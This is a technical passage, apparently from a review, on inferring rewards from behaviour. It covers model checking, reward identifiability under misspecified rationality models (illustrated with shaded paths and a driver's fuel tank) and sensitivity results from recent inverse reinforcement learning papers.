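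A fitted model can also perform a task better than the learner it was fitted to. In another example from *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, a simulated learner ignores which of three pictures is on the screen, although the picture determines the correct response. A model that uses the pictures assigns higher probability to this learner's choices than to those of a noisier learner that does use them. In free simulation, however, the model fitted to the learner that ignores the pictures learns the task much better than that learner did.

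### Checks on held-out data

Moran, Blei and Ranganath (2019), in *Holdout Predictive Checks for Bayesian Model Criticism*, split the data to avoid using it twice. They fit the model to one part, simulate data from the fitted model, and compare the simulations with the other part. In one test, a model with 100 coefficients and a loose prior badly overfitted 50 data points. The ordinary check passed the model, but the held-out check rejected it. They also found that correcting the ordinary p-value, as Hjort does, makes it easier to interpret but doesn't necessarily help to detect a wrong model. A route model with a free weight for every road has enough parameters to need a held-out check.

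Holding out random trips does not make a check on feature totals informative. With enough training data, the fitted model matches the average totals in the whole population, so it will also match them in the held-out trips. *Calibrated Model Criticism Using Split Predictive Checks* (Li and Huggins, 2022) shows that when a model gets the average of a statistic right, a held-out check may have little power even with unlimited data.

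The only error left for the check to detect is a wrong spread. In Li and Huggins's simplest example, if the real spread is twice what the model assumes, a 5% check rejects the model about a third of the time. If the real spread is half what the model assumes, the check almost never rejects it. A model that makes people look more erratic than they are can therefore pass easily. Li and Huggins also propose combining checks from several splits of the data, which is better at finding subtle errors in large data sets.

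Holding out a whole condition is more demanding. The fit doesn't guarantee that simulated drivers will make the right number of left turns after a bridge closes, so comparing feature totals becomes a real test of the model. Straub and Rothkopf tested the model this way when they predicted a fifth condition from the other four, although they scored it by likelihood.

*Identifiability and Falsifiability* (2023) shows that adding components to a model tends to make the ordinary check easier to pass. The subjective actor could therefore pass more easily than the ideal observer even if its extra components were wrong, which is another reason to check it on new conditions.

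### What published studies check

Full posterior predictive checks are well established in studies of how people learn from payoffs. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) drew 2,000 sets of parameters from the posterior and simulated the whole experiment with each. It compared simulated and real participants on how often they worked, how often they switched and how much they earned. A statistic passed if more than 97.5% of the simulated group averages were within 0.05 of the real average on a scale from 0 to 1. This rule tests whether an error is small enough to ignore, so a model won't fail over a trivial difference just because the study is large.

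Posterior predictive checks can reveal errors in the best model. *Catecholamine precursor modulation of human exploration* simulated 8,000 data sets per participant and found that the best model switched slightly too often. In *Signatures of Perseveration and Heuristic-Based Directed Exploration*, the best model repeated choices too rarely. In both cases, people stuck with their choices more than the model did.

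Some studies use the name "posterior predictive check" for a different calculation. *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task* reported how often simulated choices matched each participant's real ones, which ranged from 4.9% to 86.3%. This is a prediction score that depends on how predictable the person is. *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* (2026) simulated from the best-fitting parameters instead of the posterior. Its model matched participants' average performance but did better than them in the first trials and worse after the tenth.

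Studies that infer rewards or costs more often report prediction scores or use simulated people. Giles and Chan began with simulated people because nobody knows a real person's reward. In *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, Daptardar, Schrater and Pitkow (2019) recovered the rewards and beliefs of simulated agents. They warn that a good fit to real behavior would not show that the model is the right kind. *Inverse Decision Modeling* (2023) uses medical data to check whether its model predicts decisions about as accurately as imitation models do. This check is useful, but it doesn't test simulated behavior.

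The closest examples with real people are Straub and Rothkopf's cross-correlograms and the nine statistics that van Opheusden and colleagues used for four-in-a-row. Neither is a full check, because Straub and Rothkopf used a single set of parameters, and van Opheusden and colleagues simulated single moves in positions that people had reached, so simulated mistakes never affected later positions.

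Many methods for inferring rewards produce only one best-fitting reward, so there is no posterior to draw from. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Summary Data*, Kangasrääsiö and Kaski (2017) show that a posterior can be inferred even from very little data, such as the times a user took to complete a task. Researchers with a single best fit can still simulate behavior from it and compare that with observed behavior on statistics outside the features, but this can't show whether they have judged the uncertainty about the reward correctly. *Simulation-Based Inference* (2025) points out that an approximate posterior that has collapsed onto the best-fitting values might pass a posterior predictive check perfectly.

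## How a wrong reward can fit well

Posterior predictive checks can't reveal a wrong reward if an error in the rationality model compensates for it. Suppose walkers can cross a park by a sunny path or by a shaded one that takes a minute longer, and 70% of them take the shaded path. A researcher who assumes that walkers care only about time can still fit these choices perfectly by letting the rationality coefficient turn negative in the park, even though the fitted model gives shade no value.

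### The shaded path

Suppose the walkers really follow softmax choice with a coefficient of 1. They lose one unit of reward per minute and gain 1.847 from walking in the shade. In the park, the shaded path is better by 0.847, so 70% of walkers take it. In a nearby square, both paths are sunny and one takes a minute longer, so 73% take the shorter one.

If the reward counts only time, the sunny path is better in the park, so softmax with a single nonnegative coefficient λ can't give the shaded path a probability above 50%. Its best fit there is λ = 0, which is random choice and scores −0.693 per choice, compared with −0.611 for the true model.

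Now let the coefficient differ between places and take any sign. In the square the fitted value is 1, and in the park it is −0.847:

$$P(\text{shaded})=\frac{1}{1+e^{\lambda\times 1}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-0.847}}=0.70$$

The time-only model now scores −0.611 in the park, exactly the same as the true model, and the two also tie in the square. Each model has two fitted parameters (a coefficient and a value for shade in the true model, two coefficients in the time-only model), so AIC and BIC also tie.

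Observing more walkers in the same two places would not help distinguish the models, because they predict the same choice probabilities there, as the planner and non-planner models did for the bus data when the cost curve was unrestricted. But the time-only model implies that people in the park tend to pick the path they like less. A navigation app that used its reward would send all of them along the sunny path.

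### A limit on the coefficient, or new paths

One remedy is to require a nonnegative coefficient. The time-only model's best score in the park is then −0.693 again. If 70 of 100 walkers take the shaded path, their choices are about 3,700 times as probable under the true model as under the time-only model.

This limit helps only because most walkers take the longer path. If shade were worth 0.6 minutes, 40% would take the shaded path, and the time-only model could fit that with a coefficient of 0.4. Shade would again seem worthless, and walkers would seem less careful in the park than in the square.

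The other remedy is to observe paths on which time and shade vary independently. The table shows the share of walkers each model predicts on the shaded path, assuming the coefficient in the park stays at −0.847.

| Shaded path compared with sunny path | True model | Time-only model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute longer (observed) | 70% | 70% |
| 3 minutes longer | 24% | 93% |
| Equally long | 86% | 50% |
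| 1 minute shorter | 95% | 30% |

The third row is the hardest for the time-only model to fit. If the coefficient can change with every pair of paths, the model can fit any share of walkers whenever the times differ, so its restrictiveness is close to zero. When the times are equal, the coefficient multiplies a difference of zero, so the model predicts 50% whatever the coefficient is.

### Equivalent rewards under the right rationality model

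Many rewards produce the same behavior even when the rationality model is correct. Rawat and Rust describe a whole family of them. Pick any number h(s) for each state and change the reward to

$$r_h(s,a)=r(s,a)+\beta\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,h(s')-h(s)$$

This change, called *potential shaping*, leaves every choice probability the same. The penalty for being in a state cancels the bonus for reaching it one step earlier, leaving only a constant that depends on the starting state.

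The driver with the fuel tank loses 1 for a stop and 5 for a morning with an empty tank. If h is −5 for an empty tank and 0 otherwise, then under the new reward the driver loses nothing for an empty tank but 2.25 for driving on with a low one. A driver with this reward doesn't mind running out of fuel but hates the worry of driving on with a low tank, and stops 78% of the time, just like the original driver.

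The two drivers would react differently to a new car in which a low tank runs empty overnight only 10% of the time instead of 50%.

| Reward | Stops, old car | Stops, new car |
|---|---|---|
| Dislikes an empty tank | 78% | 37% |
| Dislikes driving on with a low tank | 78% | 83% |
| r = log π | 78% | 78% |

The reward r = log π reproduces the observed behavior exactly, as with drivers' routes. It belongs to this family, with h equal to the driver's true value function V, and it predicts the same behavior whatever the transitions are.

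Watching the driver in both cars would rule out two of these three rewards. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that behavior in two environments with sufficiently different transitions determines the reward up to a constant. Two cars aren't enough to determine it here, because the driver has a choice only when the tank is low. The two cars give only two stopping rates, which can't determine four rewards (for stopping, driving on, a full tank and an empty one).

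Some predictions are reliable even if the fitted reward is wrong. If a known penalty is added to each stop and the car stays the same, all rewards in the family predict the same new stopping rate.

### Armstrong and Mindermann's argument

The driver example assumes the rationality model is known. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what can be inferred from behavior when that model is unknown. They describe a person as a reward R and a *planner* p, which turns any reward into a policy. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the observed policy π if p(R) = π. They assume the observer knows π perfectly, so more data can't help.

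Every reward R is compatible with every policy π, because the planner could be one that outputs π whatever the reward is. We therefore can't infer anything about R from behavior alone. Armstrong and Mindermann combine this with an earlier theorem about corrupted rewards to show that, whatever an assistant does on the person's behalf, there is some reward under which it falls short of the best policy by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

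The usual response to a result like this is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the thing in question. They argue that it doesn't help:

1. A program that describes a compatible pair needs only one more instruction, "apply p to R", to output π. So no compatible pair can be much simpler than π.
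2. Several absurd pairs take only a few instructions more than π. One is the planner that always follows π, with a reward of zero for everything. Another is a planner that grabs the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else.
3. Every pair (p, R) has a mirror image (−p, −R), in which the planner does its best to minimize the opposite reward. The behavior is the same and the complexity is about the same.
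4. A pair that people would consider reasonable is more complex than the absurd ones.

Softmax choice is an example of the third step, because λR = (−λ)(−R). Walkers who love long sunny walks and have λ = −1 behave exactly like the real walkers.

The first three steps are hard to dispute, provided the programming language can express these operations briefly. The fourth is weaker. A reasonable pair is surely complicated, but it has to be compared with the shortest program for human behavior, which is also complicated. If the brain contains something like a reward and a planner, that program might work by running them. The absurd pairs would then be slightly longer than the reasonable one, because they have to include the program and add to it.

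Another objection is that the argument would also imply that physicists can't infer laws from observations. If the initial state of the universe already lists every event, a law under which nothing changes fits any history. Physicists still make progress by preferring simple theories.

*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post by one of the two authors, replies to this. If two physical theories make identical predictions, no data can change their relative probability, but that doesn't matter because either one will do for prediction. The difference does matter for preferences, because an assistant that maximizes R and one that maximizes −R make the same predictions about what the person will do next but act in opposite ways.

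Even if the reasonable pair is the simplest, it may be only slightly simpler than the alternatives. A simplicity prior halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit of program, so a mirror image that takes ten more bits is about 1,000 times less probable. But a different programming language could shift the difference by more than ten bits and make the mirror image more probable, and no observation would correct the mistake.

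The argument strongly supports the claim that some assumption must come from outside the data, and more weakly supports the claim that simplicity can't be that assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann call the additional assumptions *normative*. They point out that people often agree about when someone else is being irrational, which suggests that people share such assumptions. One is that walkers don't systematically choose what they like less, which was enough to reject the time-only model in the park.

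Data from the new paths could also reject the time-only model, because that model had to multiply a time difference by a fixed coefficient. Armstrong and Mindermann say that watching a person in many environments need not help, but they allow an unrestricted planner, which can produce any behavior on the new paths too.

### Learning the biases from data

If nobody knows the right rationality model, one could try to learn it along with the reward. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*, proposing to learn general biases from demonstrations on many similar tasks. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) report in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that Shah and colleagues concluded this is difficult without prior knowledge.

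The planner argument gives reason to expect this. More tasks help only if something stays the same across them, and researchers have to assume what that is.

Researchers can add prior knowledge by starting the search from a planner that is close to noisily rational, so that the search settles on a nearby explanation instead of a mirror image. They can also train the planner on tasks whose reward they know. In the park, they could pay some walkers only for arriving early, and pay them enough to outweigh any interest in shade. They could estimate the coefficient from those walkers' choices, then hold it fixed and estimate the value of shade from the other walkers' choices. This works only if paid walkers are as careful as unpaid ones, and money could easily make them more careful.

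### Can a small model error cause a large reward error?

Every rationality model is somewhat wrong, so it matters whether small errors in the model cause only small errors in the reward. Hong and colleagues prove one result against this and one in favor.

In the negative result, the squared error in the inferred reward weights can exceed half of its largest possible value even when the assumed choice rule is arbitrarily close to the person's true one and the recorded actions are the ones the person was most likely to take. Closeness is measured by the KL divergence between the two rules, for the state and reward where they differ most.

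The proof needs continuous actions, such as how hard to press a pedal, and it works by changing the probabilities of exactly the actions in the record. In an example based on the paper's, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. A reward weight θ near 1 favors high numbers, and a θ near 0 favors low ones. The record contains a single choice, 0.9, from which a softmax model infers that θ is near 1. But suppose that people with θ below 0.001 are a billion times as likely as the softmax model predicts to pick a number in an interval 10⁻¹³ wide around 0.9. They still land in it only about once in 16,000 choices, so the KL divergence between their choice rule and the softmax model is only about 0.001. Yet the recorded 0.9 is now overwhelming evidence that θ is near 0.

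Nobody has a quirk like that, as Hong and colleagues readily admit. Their positive result rules it out with two assumptions. A unique reward must fit the data best under the true choice rule, and the log probability of each action must be *strongly concave* in the reward weights, under both the true and the assumed rule. Strong concavity means that the log probability curves downward everywhere by at least some amount c. The expected squared error then has a limit:

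$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\hat\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2\;\le\;\frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_s\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{true}}(\cdot\mid s;\theta^*)\,\big\|\,\pi_{\text{assumed}}(\cdot\mid s;\theta^*)\big)\Big]$$

Here θ̂ is the inferred set of weights, θ* is the true one, and the average is over the states people visit.

Both policies in the theorem's formula use the true reward θ*, whereas a held-out score measures how well the assumed rule predicts with the *fitted* reward. A good held-out score therefore doesn't guarantee a nearly correct reward. In the park example, a researcher who assumes a coefficient of −0.847 would estimate the value of shade as 0 and predict perfectly. With the true value of 1.847, the same rule would give the shaded path a probability of 33%, and the KL divergence would be 0.29. With c at about 0.15 over this range, the bound on the squared error is 3.8 and the actual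 squared error is 3.4, so the theorem holds. But the researcher can't compute the bound without already knowing the true value of shade.

The constant c matters too. If a feature hardly affects behavior, c is close to zero and the bound allows almost any error.

Hong and colleagues also derive upper bounds on the KL divergence for particular biases, such as a wrong discount factor, but these bounds can be very loose. In the example of the driver with the fuel tank, assuming a discount factor of 0.89 when the true one is 0.9 gives a bound of 18. The actual divergence is below 0.0001, and even predicting the driver's choices with a coin flip would give a divergence of at most 0.69.

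Their experiments are more encouraging. In three small grid worlds, simulated people either were short-sighted or underestimated how often they would slip in the wrong direction. The error in the inferred reward grew gradually with the error in the human model. They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, with the position of the landing pad as the unknown reward. The inferred position improved as they shifted the human model from a near-optimal player toward a clone of the human players.

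However, the reward in these tests had only one unknown number, and each step in the Lunar Lander test moved the assumed model directly toward the human one. A researcher who adds flexibility to improve a held-out score doesn't know which changes bring the model closer to the human one, and may end up with a negative coefficient, as in the park example.

### Skalse and Abate's stricter standard

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, judge an inferred reward by whether it ranks policies as the true reward does. Two rewards rank all policies in the same order only if they differ by potential shaping, by a positive scale factor, or by how they spread the same expected reward over the possible next states. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, turn this criterion into a measure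 of how far apart two rewards are. They remove the differences that don't affect the ranking, scale both rewards to length 1, and take half the distance between them. The result is 0 for rewards that rank policies identically and 1 for rewards that rank them in reverse order.

They object to Hong and colleagues' use of squared error in the weights. This error is large between a reward and 100 times that reward, even though both rank everything alike, and small between a tiny reward and its negative, even though they rank everything in opposite order. They also object to the assumption of a unique best-fitting reward, which is usually false, and say that nobody has established when strong concavity holds. Hong and colleagues acknowledge the uniqueness problem and give a navigation example in which concavity fails.

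By this stricter standard, the results are mostly negative.

| Result | Conditions | Error in the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues, worst case | Continuous actions, and a bias placed exactly on the recorded ones | Can exceed half the largest squared error |
| Hong and colleagues, bound | Unique best reward, both choice rules strongly concave | At most 2/c times the model error at the true reward |
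| Skalse and Abate, slightly wrong policy | Choice rule continuous in the reward, all rewards of some size allowed | No guarantee below a distance of 1 |
| Skalse and Abate, wrong discount factor or transitions | All rewards allowed, any size of mistake | No guarantee below a distance of 0.5 |
| Skalse and Abate, wrong rationality coefficient | One coefficient for all states, unlimited data | Ranking of policies is exactly right |

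The problem in the third row is minor for most purposes. If shade is worth 1.01 minutes, 50.25% of walkers take the shaded path, and if it is worth 0.99 minutes, 49.75% do. A tiny error in the observed shares can therefore reverse the ranking of the two paths, but a walker who takes the worse path loses only a hundredth of a minute. The error would matter if walkers chose almost at random because they couldn't judge the paths, since one path might then be much better than the other.

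The discount-factor result depends on some very strange rewards. For example, potential shaping with h = −1,000 for an empty tank gives the driver a reward of −450 for driving on with a low tank and +995 for a morning with an empty tank. At a discount factor of 0.9, the driver still stops 78.0% of the time, but at 0.89 the two numbers no longer cancel and the driver stops 99.8% of the time. With the original reward, the same change only lowers the rate from 78.0% to 77.6%.

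Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the set of possible rewards might avoid these results, as long as the set still contains the true reward. A reward with a few weights on time, cost and turns leaves little room for huge canceling terms, less than a reward with a free weight for every road.

The last row shows that a wrong constant for the rationality coefficient only rescales the reward, which is reassuring for researchers who set the coefficient by convention. This holds only if the reward is free to rescale. If the researcher fixes the penalty for a minute at 1 and assumes a coefficient of 2, the 70% in the park implies that shade is worth 1.42 minutes instead of 1.85. The result also doesn't cover a coefficient that varies by place.

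### A coefficient for each state

People are better at some parts of a task than others, so there are good reasons to let the coefficient vary. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, proposes this for robots that work alongside people and need to know where a person is likely to make mistakes. The reward and the coefficient are both weighted sums of the state's features φ(s), with weights w and v:

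$$P(\text{trajectory})\propto\exp\Big\{\sum_s \big(v\cdot\varphi(s)\big)\big(w\cdot\varphi(s)\big)\Big\}$$

Swapping v and w doesn't change this formula, so what looks like a person's reward could equally describe where the person is careful. Lerner notes that with one person the two sets of weights are redundant and cannot be told apart.

Lerner's added constraint is to study several people who share a reward but differ in where they are careful. This is reasonable if an experimenter has given everyone the same goal, and it prevents the swap if people's coefficients differ. It does not prevent errors that everyone shares. If all walkers like shade, a shared time-only reward still fits, with a negative coefficient in the park for each walker. Lerner recovered the parameters of a simulated agent on a small grid, and planned but did not run tests on human Overcooked games.

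### A coefficient for each feature

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, let the coefficient vary by feature. A person who shows a robot arm how to carry coffee across a table may concentrate on keeping the cup upright and forget about the laptop. Their model is

$$P(\text{trajectory})\propto\exp\Big\{\sum_i\lambda_i\,w_i\,\varphi_i(\text{trajectory})\Big\},\qquad \lambda_i\ge 0$$

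where φ_i is a feature's total along the trajectory, w_i says how much the person cares about it, and λ_i says how consistently the person attended to it. Only the product of the two affects behavior. If the arm passes the laptop at all sorts of distances, the person may not care about the laptop (w_i = 0) or may not have been paying attention to it (λ_i = 0), and the demonstrations are equally probable either way.

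Merker and colleagues constrain the model in several ways. The coefficients can't be negative, so attention can't reverse a preference. Each is set to one of two values, low or high, which the researchers tune in advance on simulated people. The method assigns the low value to a feature that varies widely across demonstrations, and uses a language model to exclude features irrelevant to the task. Most importantly, the robot then names the feature it is uncertain about and asks for new demonstrations. These distinguish between rewards that fit the earlier demonstrations equally well, as the new paths did in the park.

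The request was tested with 12 people and a real robot arm. The quality of the learned reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.021 on average when the robot named the neglected feature. It fell by 0.018 when the robot only asked for more demonstrations, and by 0.016 when it first showed what it had learned.

The differences are statistically clear but small. In this test the robot always named the right feature. The experimenters had told participants to care about all four features, so the study can't show whether the method recognizes real indifference. Outside the lab, a person asked about the laptop might steer around it just because the robot brought it up.

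### Declaring how far from optimal people are

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need a detailed rationality model. Researchers declare how far from optimal each person's behavior might be, then keep every reward under which no one exceeds the limit declared for them. Adding a person can shrink this set but never enlarge it.

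In the park, suppose the researcher declares that walkers lose at most 0.3 minutes' worth of reward per choice on average. If shade is worth w minutes and w is below 1, the 70% who take the shaded path each lose 1 − w. If w is above 1, the 30% who take the sunny path each lose w − 1. The limit therefore requires

$$0.7\,(1-w)\le 0.3\quad\text{and}\quad 0.3\,(w-1)\le 0.3,$$

so w lies between 0.57 and 2. The time-only reward, with w = 0, is out, because walkers would be losing 0.7 minutes per choice. The true value of 1.847 is in.

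The answer is a range instead of a single number, but it doesn't depend on softmax or any other particular pattern of mistakes. Kim and colleagues prove that a softmax model with a separate coefficient for each person, set from the same declared limits, can do worse. They construct data sets that leave almost no doubt about what is optimal, yet the softmax model picks a reward under which the optimal behavior falls short of the best by a fixed amount. They trace this kind of failure to maximum likelihood, which tends to give high rewards to whatever people do often, including common mistakes.

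The method's accuracy depends on the declared limits. If the researcher had declared a limit of 0.1 minutes, the range would be 0.86 to 1.33, which looks more precise but excludes the true value. The researcher could not tell from the walkers' choices that the limit was too strict.
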